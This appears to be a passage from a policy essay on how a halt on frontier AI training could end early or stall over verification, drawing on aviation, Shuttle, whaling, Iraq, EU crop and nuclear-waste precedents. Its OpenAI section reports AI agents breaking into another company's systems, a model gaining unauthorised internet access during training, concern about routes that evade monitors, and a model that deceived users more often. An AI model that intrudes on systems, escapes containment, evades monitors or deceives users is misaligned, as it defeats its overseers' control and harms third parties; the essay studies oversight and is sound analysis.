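Boeing repeatedly estimated when the aircraft would return to service. In July it told investors that it had assumed approval early in the fourth quarter when preparing its accounts. In November it said that deliveries could resume in December and passenger flights in January. It had ordinary reasons to give dates, because investors want estimates and airlines have to plan schedules and train pilots. But it was also still building about 42 of the aircraft a month that it could not deliver, and by December it had about 400 in storage. A data centre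 can serve other customers during a halt, but the stored aircraft had no other use.

Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator, met Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, on 12 December 2019. Before the meeting, the FAA told congressional committees by email that Boeing was pursuing an unrealistic schedule. Dickson was more worried by the perception that some of Boeing's public statements were "designed to force FAA into taking quicker action". Boeing gave up on getting approval by the end of 2019. Before that month ended, it had announced that it would suspend production and had replaced Muilenburg.

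The FAA had already taken steps to protect the review. In November Dickson sent its head of aviation safety a memo telling the staff to take whatever time they needed. The FAA also said it would issue the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, a job it could otherwise have delegated to Boeing. In 2020 it carried out its own test flights, published the proposed changes for comment, and had outside experts review the work. Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft before he approved it. Boeing had hoped to resume deliveries in December 2019, but the FAA did not lift the grounding until 18 November 2020.

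Some of that time went to problems that Boeing had not solved by December 2019. In January 2020 it disclosed another software fault, which affected a check the computers ran at start-up. It also recommended simulator training for pilots, which it had previously said they didn't need. So the November dates were premature by Boeing's own later account, whatever its motives for announcing them.

A certifying body for AI verification might not be able to resist pressure as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA could legally keep the aircraft on the ground and had its own test pilots. It also had a strong reason to be strict, because it had approved the original design after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing. Even so, the Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2020 that Boeing officials had improperly coached pilots during a simulator test of reaction times. The FAA replied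 that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If the committee was right, Boeing influenced a test run by the regulator, even while under intense scrutiny.

### Three unmet recommendations and a Shuttle launch

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and punctured the wing. The investigators found that schedule pressure had influenced decisions at NASA before the flight. Managers had received a screensaver that counted down to a deadline for building the International Space Station. The investigators made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the Shuttle flew again.

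NASA appointed a panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check whether it had met the 15 recommendations for resuming shuttle flights. In June 2005 the group found that NASA had met 12 and had not fully met the other three. The shuttle's external tank could still shed dangerous debris, NASA had not toughened the orbiter enough against damage, and astronauts had no proven way to repair serious damage in orbit.

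On the first point, the investigators had asked NASA to start an aggressive programme to stop the tank's insulation from shedding any debris. NASA had begun such a programme and removed the foam ramp that broke off on Columbia's last flight, and its engineers did not believe they could prevent every loss of foam. A sympathetic panel could have judged that NASA had met the recommendation in substance. The task group did not, but its job was only to assess the recommendations. The decision to fly belonged to NASA, whose administrator, Michael Griffin, accepted the remaining risk.

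Discovery lifted off on 26 July 2005. About two minutes into the flight, the tank shed a piece of foam weighing roughly 0.4 kilograms, about half as much as the piece that struck Columbia. It missed the orbiter. The foam came from a part of the tank that NASA had considered changing before the launch but decided to leave alone. NASA suspended further flights the next day, with the crew still in orbit, and the Shuttle programme manager, Bill Parsons, admitted they had been wrong about the foam. The Shuttle did not fly again for almost a year.

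Seven members of the task group added their own criticisms to its final report, published after the flight. They thought NASA had worked towards a series of launch dates that were always close, which discouraged it from attempting larger changes. This harm from announcing dates is less obvious than a skipped test. Engineers who expect to launch in four months will choose a repair that takes four months, and after several postponements they may have spent two years on such repairs.

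The 2005 launch is an imperfect example of a false readiness claim because nobody hid the three shortfalls. An independent panel publicly identified the right problem a month before it recurred, and the stoppage ended anyway. Griffin also had reasons to fly. Some questions about the tank were hard to settle on the ground, and the crew could inspect the orbiter in space and shelter on the space station if they found serious damage. He made a similar decision in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recommended against launching because of other foam on the tank. That flight returned safely.

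The same argument is weaker for AI verification. Foam that comes off a shuttle's tank appears on camera within minutes, and NASA could stop flying the next day. When a verification system misses a secret training run, there is no visible sign of the failure, and its users may take the lack of detections as evidence that it works.

The absolute wording of the recommendation on debris probably also made the final decision harder. If nobody can meet a standard, someone eventually has to set it aside, and by then the people most eager to restart have a good argument for doing so. A requirement that inspectors detect every forbidden training run would have the same problem. A required detection rate, with a stated number of trials, would leave less room for that argument.

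### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are much closer to an AI halt, but no other party had a right to check them. They also concerned whether OpenAI could contain its models during training, not whether rivals could monitor each other.

The earlier pause followed a cyberattack in July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when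 the post came out, but smaller-scale training continued.

The second reason for stopping was that an unreleased model, Astra, appeared to have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That policy had committed the company to pausing development at this level while it worked out further safeguards, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI had therefore decided in advance what should trigger a pause, but its August post was much less definite about what should end one. The company wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest run, but did not say how much would be enough.

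OpenAI decided for itself which work could restart. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected workloads one at a time. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. Restarting in parts allows some work to continue without declaring everything ready. OpenAI also avoided Boeing's mistake with dates. It would not say when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian-language report based on The Guardian's coverage.

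On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had gained limited access to the internet during training. It paused training again, this time for its most capable models generally. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed, Arab News reported.

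An outsider could not have used that standard to decide whether OpenAI was ready, because confidence is a state of mind and almost any improvement counts as an additional safeguard. The statement did not specify how strong the safeguards had to be or what test result would have kept training stopped.

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began. It explained the decision on 23 October, after three weeks of training, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before the restart, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it repaired the several weaknesses they found. It also moved frontier model training offline, though models could still practise on stored copies of web pages. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes a passage in which the company describes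 offline training as the responsible choice given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

Training without live internet access is a sensible response to safeguards of uncertain strength. OpenAI restricted the activity so that it relied less on its safeguards, rather than relaxing the standard until the original activity passed. Negotiators could do something similar at the end of a halt by allowing only the kinds of training that inspectors had shown they could check. The restriction helps only while it lasts, though, and a company that finds offline training slower or less useful will want to remove it.

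### What a company's judgement of itself is worth

OpenAI has a better case for its decision than one would guess from the phrase "only when we are confident". It stopped work though no regulator had ordered it to, and said in August that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Monitoring alone was using about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. The company looked for faults in its own defences and published an account of what it found. Its engineers also know the systems better than any outsider and could stop a run without waiting for an inspector.

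OpenAI said the tests before its October restart had found no route to the internet that its agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This leaves open routes that are hard to exploit and routes that the monitors would notice. Accepting some routes that the monitors would notice can be reasonable, because a good monitor gives people time to stop the model. But the claim of readiness then depends heavily on the monitors, and outsiders had little independent evidence about them. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had found flaws in the monitoring system as it stood in July and had not verified OpenAI's later repairs, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

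The September failure shows that the earlier safeguards were not good enough for at least one of the runs that OpenAI had allowed. It doesn't show that OpenAI had hurried, because a careful company could have made the same mistake, particularly as models became more capable. A winter without incidents wouldn't prove that the October decision was right either, since training can go well for months with weak safeguards if nothing tests them.

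An outsider should give less weight to a company's announcement that its safeguards are ready if the company would often say the same when they weren't. Suppose the outsider initially gives the safeguards an even chance of being adequate, and the company would declare adequate safeguards ready 95 per cent of the time. If it would also declare inadequate ones ready half the time, its announcement raises the chance that the safeguards are adequate to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or 66 per cent. If it would make that mistake only 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 90 per cent. The announcement could be worded identically in both cases, and nobody has a long enough record of OpenAI's decisions to estimate how often it would make that mistake.

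OpenAI has reached the unwelcome answer at least once. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, and it reportedly deceived users more often. The decision shows that OpenAI does not approve everything it builds. But a model that deceives its users is also a worse product, and OpenAI still had the predecessor to sell, so the decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model were commercially excellent and the doubts concerned only the safeguards around its training.

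## How could verification be delayed on purpose?

A party can prolong a halt by keeping open the question of whether verification works, and it can do this while still taking part in the process. This is easier than ending a halt early, which requires convincing somebody that verification works. Finke warns that somebody may pay to keep an agreement in force after the danger has passed. If so, a good condition for relaxing the limits has to reflect the true risk even when people are trying to distort it.

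Governments have had many opportunities to delay similar work in other fields. Lifting the bans on commercial whaling and Iraqi oil exports, and the European Union's halt on approving genetically modified crops, came to depend on completing a system of control. In each case, some governments had reasons to prefer that the system remain unfinished.

### Ways to hold up the work

The most direct way to delay verification is to refuse the access it requires. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. They include auditors stationed inside AI companies, interviews with researchers, reviews of training code, and records that companies hand over on request. Many of these need the inspected party's cooperation. A government could take two months to clear each auditor and another month to arrange each interview,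 citing a plausible security reason each time. Scher also suggests that an international judge could approve searches, but the host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment and could stall from the start by rejecting candidates.

Underfunding verification leaves less evidence than turning inspectors away. Scher acknowledges that some of the 28 methods are not ready for use, and somebody has to pay to develop them. A state could delay that work by pledging money and paying it nine months late. It could also delay verification by underfunding only one part of the system. Suppose training can resume only when ten parts all work, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready by the agreed date. The chance that all ten will be ready on time is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If one party controls the money for a single part and makes sure that part is late, the chance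 falls to zero.

Disputes over definitions can keep verification work from starting. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should forbid, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Until they settle it, nobody can design a fair test of whether inspectors would detect forbidden research.

Demanding near-certain detection sounds responsible but can add years to verification. At five trials a week, inspectors who find every hidden training run need about 12 weeks to complete the 60 trials that would show their miss rate is below about 5 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials, or over a year, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials, or more than eleven years. For small-scale research, no number of trials may be enough. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, which found that developers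 had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, so a party that insists on one is in effect asking for a permanent halt.

A party that wants delay can also set new conditions once others have met its earlier ones. If the agreement requires every party to accept that verification is ready, that party can keep saying no.

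Finke describes two less obvious ways to prolong the limits. If the limits relax only after a period without AI-related incidents, someone who wants to keep them could cause an incident. If they relax only once a particular state has joined a global AI development project, that state can keep them in place by staying out.

All of these except staging an incident can also be done in good faith. Security services worry about foreign auditors, finance ministries pay many bills late, and a careful engineer may want another thousand trials. Talks that have already run for years make it easier to see what a delay looks like from outside and how hard it is to interpret.

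### Whaling: a pause that waited for inspectors

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body through which governments regulate whaling, voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the IWC promised to keep the ban under review and to assess its effects by 1990 at the latest. According to the UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*, a policy paper that followed the IWC's 2008 meeting, governments wanted the pause to give them time to consider new regulations and to let depleted populations recover.

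The IWC did not really carry out the promised review. It lacked the data to assess the moratorium's effects, so its scientists assessed the whale populations instead. They also spent over eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches from population estimates and past catches. It would forbid hunting any population below 54 per cent of its natural size and let populations grow to more than 70 per cent.

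The IWC's scientific committee backed the procedure unanimously, but in May 1993 the member governments declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". He also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Governments still had to agree on humane killing and on observers who could stop a fleet from exceeding its quota.

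The governments accepted the procedure a year later, in the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994). They agreed that it completed the main scientific work, but barred its use until they had also adopted a larger package, the Revised Management Scheme, which had to include an effective system of inspection and observation. They had good reason to require inspection, because the IWC had recently learned that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales.

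From then on, the whaling moratorium closely resembled an AI halt that ends when verification is ready. Most of the remaining work was checking, and many of the governments doing it did not want whaling to resume. Michael Jack, a British minister, told Parliament in June 1995 that he was pleased to report the moratorium was still in force "and unweakened", according to Hansard (1995), the official record. In the same answer he said there had been little progress on the inspection scheme and the two sides were still far apart. Britain was insisting on a scheme that was "fully effective, comprehensive and enforceable".

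Whaling countries helped draft the inspection rules. Japan had written a revised set by 2000, according to the IWC's *Annual Report 2000* (2000). But according to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, an official history of the talks, a meeting in Monaco in February 2001 still left open how many international observers to have, how to track the ships, how often to report catches, and who would pay. In 2004 the IWC's chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a compromise. The moratorium would end on a set date, whaling would at first take place only in national waters, perhaps for five years, and DNA registers would help expose illegal catches. Some governments thought this was a good basis for further work. Others objected to the measures for checking catches and enforcing the rules, and to any link between adopting the scheme and ending the moratorium.

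A working group then spent the winter on the chairman's proposal. At least one country opposed each element, and the group decided to write further options instead of seeking compromises, so most elements ended up with more options than they started with. The IWC's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) summarizes the state of the talks and lists 13 elements, each with two to five options. Choosing one option for each element would have allowed about three million different packages, though this figure is rough because some options could be combined. Every element still had an unsettled policy question, but several had no technical questions left. The experts on DNA registers had done nearly all they could until governments chose between a national system and an international one.

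In June 2005 Japan proposed its own text, which would have ended the moratorium. It needed three-quarters of the votes and got 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. The working group stopped its collective work in early 2006, and that summer it confirmed the talks were at an impasse. The IWC scheduled no further formal work on the scheme for the following year.

### Two accounts of the whaling impasse

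Governments that favoured whaling said their opponents had never intended to finish the work. In the working group, some delegations complained that others were raising issues unrelated to sustainable whaling to slow progress. In the IWC's *St. Kitts and Nevis Declaration* (2006), pro-whaling governments argued that the moratorium was clearly meant to be temporary and was no longer necessary, and accused campaign groups of using threats to direct government policy. The declaration passed by 33 votes to 32, according to 和仁's Japanese-language paper *捕鯨、その現代的視点*. Lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority.

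Governments on the other side replied that they could oppose commercial whaling and still take a full part in the talks. If whaling ever resumed, they wanted controls at least as good as those in other international agreements. They also had a serious complaint about scientific whaling, because the whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales for research, outside the commercial limits. Britain argued that the annual kill had risen considerably since the moratorium began. New Zealand thought it unacceptable to set up an elaborate inspection scheme while leaving these permits unlimited. Whaling governments answered that the permits were their sovereign right, and that they would subtract research catches from the total for species open to commercial hunting.

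Both accounts contain a good deal of truth. The British government wrote that there was no humane way to kill a whale at sea and that it opposed all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal communities. It still wanted the inspection scheme completed, but held that its adoption should be "quite separate" from any decision about the moratorium. Under that arrangement, whaling governments would have accepted observers, tracking devices and DNA registers without any assurance of being allowed to hunt, so they had little reason to hurry. But they also refused a binding limit on scientific whaling that might have won over some of their opponents, and British tactics were not to blame for that refusal.

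The impasse also released Iceland from a promise. When it rejoined the IWC, Iceland undertook not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the scheme were making progress. In October 2006, a few months after the talks had stalled, the Government of Iceland (2006) announced that commercial whaling would resume. The promise gave opponents of whaling a reason to keep the talks going, but it also gave Iceland a reason to welcome a stalemate. Negotiators of an AI halt might be tempted to include a similar promise, such as one not to train while verification talks are making progress, and they should expect the same problem.

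Japan waited longer to resume commercial whaling. In 2018 the IWC rejected its proposal to let countries with opposing views on whaling coexist within the organisation, and that December Japan gave notice that it would leave. It withdrew on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next month, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Whaling in Japan* recounts. In its *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), the Government of Japan blamed the withdrawal on members that would tolerate no whaling at all. It promised to hunt only in its own waters, to end its lethal research programmes in the Antarctic and the North Pacific, and to calculate its catch limits by the IWC's own procedure. The IWC's scientists had finished that procedure in the early 1990s, and Japan began using it a quarter of a century later, outside the organisation and without the international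 inspection scheme.

A government that wanted as little whaling as possible could be fairly satisfied with this outcome. The moratorium was still in force when Japan left, more than thirty years after it began, and Japan stopped killing whales in the Antarctic. However, the main whaling countries now hunted under rules they set themselves. The same drawback would be much more serious in an AI halt. Killing a few hundred minke whales a year does not endanger any other country, whereas one major state that lost patience and left an AI halt could complete the training run that the halt was supposed to prevent.

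### Iraq: sanctions with a disputed end

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council responded with a trade embargo. After Iraq's defeat, the Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and its nuclear weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency would check the nuclear part and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would check the rest.

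Paragraph 22 of the resolution tied the end of the oil embargo to this work. The ban on buying Iraqi goods would lapse once the Council had approved a fund to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had done everything required of it on weapons. Paragraph 21 was vaguer, with the Council to review the restrictions on sales to Iraq in light of the country's general policies and practices. Iraq's leaders could therefore reasonably expect verified disarmament to restore their oil income, though not to end every sanction.

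American leaders soon said otherwise. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want to lift sanctions as long as Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should be lifted once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, which some governments held. That November, after Iraq had expelled American inspectors, President Clinton said that sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". The United States could use its veto in the Council to block the lifting of sanctions.

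Iraq's concealment came first, however. In its initial declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons. It did not admit producing biological agents until July 1995, or putting them into weapons until after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan that August.

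The secret destruction made verification extremely hard to finish. Iraq said the weapons were gone, and they mostly were. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. But Iraq could not prove it, and inspectors who had read several years of false declarations had good reason to ask for more documents. An American official who simply wanted the embargo to continue would have asked for the same documents, so in 1996 nobody could have told the two motives apart from the request alone.

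The American position weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate. In October 1994 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, reported that a long-term system for monitoring Iraqi industry was provisionally operating. Russia and France wanted to offer Iraq some prospect of relief in return, but the United States opposed this. Iraq damaged its own case that month by moving troops towards Kuwait. In August 1998 it suspended work with the disarmament inspectors. On 30 October the Council offered a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance, but American diplomats would not accept a clear commitment that completing disarmament would end the oil embargo. Iraq stopped cooperating altogether the next day. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

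Iraq's concealment began before Bush spoke, so American statements did not cause it. Iraq made its most important disclosures after Kamel defected, when its leaders feared that he would reveal the programme anyway, rather than in response to the promise of relief. But by 1998 the United States had removed the main peaceful reason for Iraq to keep cooperating with inspectors. Iraqi officials could argue that they would face sanctions with or without inspectors, and American policy made that hard to deny.

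Each side also had a plausible reason for its behaviour. American officials could say that Saddam would rebuild his weapons once he had the money, and the Iraq Survey Group later found that he wanted to regain the ability to make them after sanctions ended. Iraq said it restricted access to some sites because inspectors were spying on its leadership, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. A government that refuses inspectors on grounds of espionage may therefore be right about the espionage even if it is also hiding a violation.

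The main difference from an AI halt is that only Iraq was inspected. It had been defeated and had to disarm, while the country most determined to keep the embargo lost little from it. Under a mutual AI halt, the United States and China would inspect each other, so either could respond to a delay with one of its own. An American official who kept changing the requirements for completion would also prolong the halt in American training. That should discourage the tactic, except among people who want American training to stay stopped.

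### Europe's crop approvals and the test of undue delay

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, without passing a law requiring this. Under the rules at the time, a company applied to one member state, whose regulators assessed the crop. If other states objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to draft a decision and submit it to a committee of national officials, then to ministers if the committee did not agree. Officials could stall an application at any of these stages just by not passing it on.

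In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals of genetically modified products until the EU had rules for labelling them and tracing them through the supply chain. Together they had enough votes to stop ministers from approving a crop. The Commission could then have approved it on its own authority, but it was reluctant to override the five countries and largely avoided doing so for several years.

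The five states got the labelling and tracing rules they had asked for. The EU adopted the rules in September 2003 and applied them from April 2004, and the Commission approved a variety of sweet maize in May 2004. Several of the five still voted against the maize once the rules were in place, which raises some doubt about whether their demand was honest caution. But labelling may have been only part of their objection, or they may have had separate doubts about that maize.

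The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. A WTO agreement on food safety and plant health requires governments to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". The EU denied that it had a moratorium. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one in practice, from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused undue delay. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

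The panel judged the time an application had taken by whether there was a good reason for it, not by its length alone. A government may take as long as it reasonably needs to determine, with adequate confidence, whether a product meets its requirements. Waiting for better legislation was not a good reason, because regulators could have decided each application under existing law. Incomplete science was not a sufficient reason by itself either, because regulators who were unsure could have refused a crop or approved it with conditions. The EU had to reach a decision, but the panel did not require it to approve any genetically modified crops and did not rule on whether they were safe.

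The great advantage of the "undue delay" test is that nobody has to prove a motive. The panel might never have been able to show that France was secretly hostile to biotechnology. It only had to look at what officials had done with an application over, say, eighteen months and decide whether the assessment required that time. Parties to an AI halt could apply the same test to a state that has had a draft inspection protocol for months without approving it.

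The test would need to change before it could be applied to the readiness of AI verification. The WTO panel expected regulators to use the existing law instead of waiting for a better one. That is tolerable for a single crop, which a government can refuse. If the existing standard for AI verification could not detect a secret training run, deciding under it would mean either restarting without adequate checks or issuing a formal refusal that settled nothing. A better test is whether anyone has used the extra time to improve the standard. Also, no court could order the United States or China to hurry. The WTO panel took more than three years from the complaint to its report, and European approvals had already restarted by then.

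### Telling caution from obstruction

An honest objector usually keeps asking for the same thing. If inspectors must find nine out of ten hidden training runs, and the demand rises to 99 out of 100 in the week they succeed, the other parties should be suspicious. But they shouldn't treat every change as bad faith. Opponents of whaling had a sound reason to ask for tougher inspection after learning about the Soviet catches, and there will be many such reasons in AI as algorithms improve. The change in a demand should match the new evidence. An improvement that halves the chips needed for a forbidden run justifies looking for clusters half the size, but not reopening an agreement on who pays the inspectors.

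An objector's reasons should also be specific enough to test and relevant to the purpose of the verification. This can be awkward, as Norway found in the whaling talks. It had been putting an inspector on every whaling boat, at a cost of about €750,000 a year, and wanted to replace the inspectors with an electronic monitor called the blue box. The device recorded a boat's position and speed and detected when the crew fired a harpoon or hauled in a whale. Norway tried it on 13 boats in 2004 and 29 in 2005. It cost less than £8,500 per boat, including installation.

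Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Germany and Spain objected that the box could not record how long a whale took to die or how many rifle shots the crew had fired. They were right, but those details have little to do with whether a country exceeds its quota, and checking that was the inspectors' main task under the 1994 resolution. New Zealand also objected that the box could not identify the species. That did matter for quotas, but Norway had an answer, because its whalers took a DNA sample from every animal. Most of this should have reassured a government that wanted only to enforce catch limits, but not one that cared about cruelty. These governments had raised concerns about cruelty for years, so they had not invented the issue to defeat the box.

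Perhaps the most revealing sign of sincerity is whether a state helps to resolve its own objection. Suppose a state refuses to let foreign auditors read its companies' code because they might steal it. One of Scher's proposals is to have an AI system screen the code and report only possible violations, so that no foreign auditor sees the rest. Scher notes that inspectors would have to be sure that all the right code went through the system and that nobody had tricked it. A state sincerely worried about theft has good reason to send engineers to work on those problems. If the state instead rejects the screening system too and proposes nothing else, its worry becomes much less believable.

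Helping with verification can also be deceptive. Several opponents of whaling worked hard on the inspection scheme. Britain led the drafting of a paper on enforcing the rules, and New Zealand, Sweden and Britain wrote another setting out a system for documenting catches. Both papers were serious, and both gave the other side more to argue about. An offer of help is better evidence of good faith if the party also says what result would satisfy it. Britain never promised that a finished scheme would end the moratorium. Clinton made clear that disarmament alone would not end the sanctions on Iraq.

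These signs will be harder to read in AI than they were in whaling. The IWC published the reports, so anyone can look up what Britain or Japan said about observers. Objections to AI inspections will often concern the security of a particular data centre or the secrets in a particular piece of code, and the objecting state will say, sometimes truthfully, that it cannot explain further without compromising them. The other side can still ask for an alternative that protects the secret and record how long the state takes to provide one.

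## Could a halt become permanent because nobody finishes the work?

Verification can stay unfinished without anyone obstructing it if no one with the power to finish the work has enough reason to. From outside, this neglect looks much like deliberate delay, since in both cases deadlines pass and draft protocols go unread. One way to tell them apart is to offer to do the work. A government that has merely neglected its part of an inspection scheme will usually welcome someone else's draft, while one that wants delay will find fault with it.

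Neglect is also harder to punish. The threat of a penalty could still lead a ministry to give the work higher priority, but only if somebody is watching closely enough to impose one, and those responsible for watching may have lost interest too.

### How the work gets left

A halt that works removes the danger that made verification urgent. In the weeks after an AI disaster, a president would make time to discuss inspectors. After two years in which nobody has trained a more dangerous model, an official who wants another $500 million for verification would be competing with a war, a recession or an election for the president's attention.

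The agenda of the next US Congress shows some of the subjects that verification would compete with for attention. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers' plans to investigate AI companies, chip sales to China, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's Starlink, among other things. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Several committees can each want a share of a subject without any of them wanting responsibility for all of it. Verification would have the same problem inside a government, because it involves spies, diplomats, trade officials and engineers from different ministries.

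Engineers who can design tamper-resistant monitoring also leave, because they have other job offers and a project that has lost the president's attention is a poor place to build a career. The field is already small, and better algorithms and new chips keep adding to the remaining staff's work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that verification needs 400 person-years of work and technical change adds another 40 every year. A steady team of 100 finishes in under seven years. If the team shrinks by 15 per cent a year, it never finishes, even though nobody has decided to stop or delay the work. The remaining work falls more slowly each year, reaches about 225 person-years after six years, and then starts to grow.

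Unlike most neglected work, stalled verification would bring officials loud, persistent complaints from AI developers with billions of dollars waiting on a restart. But developers could also get their restart by lobbying for an exemption or for repeal, and either might be cheaper than paying for years of engineering. Their pressure therefore makes a permanent halt less likely without making finished verification much more likely.

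### California's wait for a place to put nuclear waste

California has had a conditional halt on new nuclear power plants since June 1976, when the state barred them until there was a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. This waste is mostly spent reactor fuel and stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The state acted a few days before voters rejected Proposition 15, a stricter measure, by about two to one. The law exempted plants already under way, including Diablo Canyon.

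To lift the ban, the California Energy Commission, which licenses power plants, has to find that a demonstrated means of permanent disposal exists and has federal approval. It then reports the finding to the state legislature, which can reject it. A disposal site does not have to be open by then. The standard is fairly modest, but nobody in California can meet it, because only federal agencies can approve a method of disposal and only Congress can pay for the programme. The commission concluded in 1978 that the condition had not been met, and reaffirmed this in 2005.

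The federal government tried to build a repository for spent nuclear fuel. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, passed in December 1982, the Department of Energy signed contracts to start taking spent fuel from utilities by 31 January 1998. Utilities paid for the programme through a fee of a tenth of a cent on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and in 2008 the department applied for a licence to build there. Nevada fought the plan throughout. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. A federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review in 2013, but the commission had only about $11 million left for it. In January 2015 its staff finished their safety report, which found that the design met most of the requirements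 but that the government still lacked some of the land and water rights.

Yucca Mountain failed partly because Nevada deliberately opposed it, but neglect better describes what happened afterwards. The spent fuel sits in pools and in steel and concrete casks, mostly at the plants that produced it, and has caused no disaster. Utilities sued over the missed deadline and have collected more than $10 billion in damages. The money comes from a standing federal fund for court judgments rather than the Department of Energy's budget, so taxpayers bear a large cost, but no official has to choose between paying it and finding another site.

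The obstacle is mainly political, since Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel at Onkalo. But that repository does not lift California's ban, because the law requires American approval.

Two Californian utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The US Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in April 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. California had justified the ban on economic grounds, saying that plants might have to shut down unpredictably, at great cost, if their waste had nowhere to go. States may regulate the economics of power plants, and the justices declined to look for a hidden motive. They also remarked that states might conclude from the new federal waste law that licensing could resume. The Court left that decision to the states, and California did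 not resume licensing.

The WTO panel on genetically modified crops also avoided judging motives, but it could ask whether officials had a good reason for taking as long as they did. No one could bring that complaint against California, because someone else was responsible for the unfinished work.

The ban was still in force in 2025, when a bill in the state assembly proposed exempting small modular reactors. But in 2022 the California legislature had voted to let an existing plant, Diablo Canyon, run until 2030, about five years longer than planned. Keeping it open eased the electricity shortage and so reduced some of the pressure to allow new reactors. Existing AI models could have a similar effect during a halt, because fewer people will demand new models if the current ones serve them well.

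The law was responsible for only some of the reactors that California did not build. It stopped at least one project, Sundesert, which a San Diego utility abandoned in 1978 after legislators refused to exempt it. But after that year American utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades, mostly because of cost and weak demand. So for much of the time it has been in force, the ban prohibited something few companies wanted to do, whereas several of the world's richest companies very much want to do the frontier AI work that a halt would prohibit.

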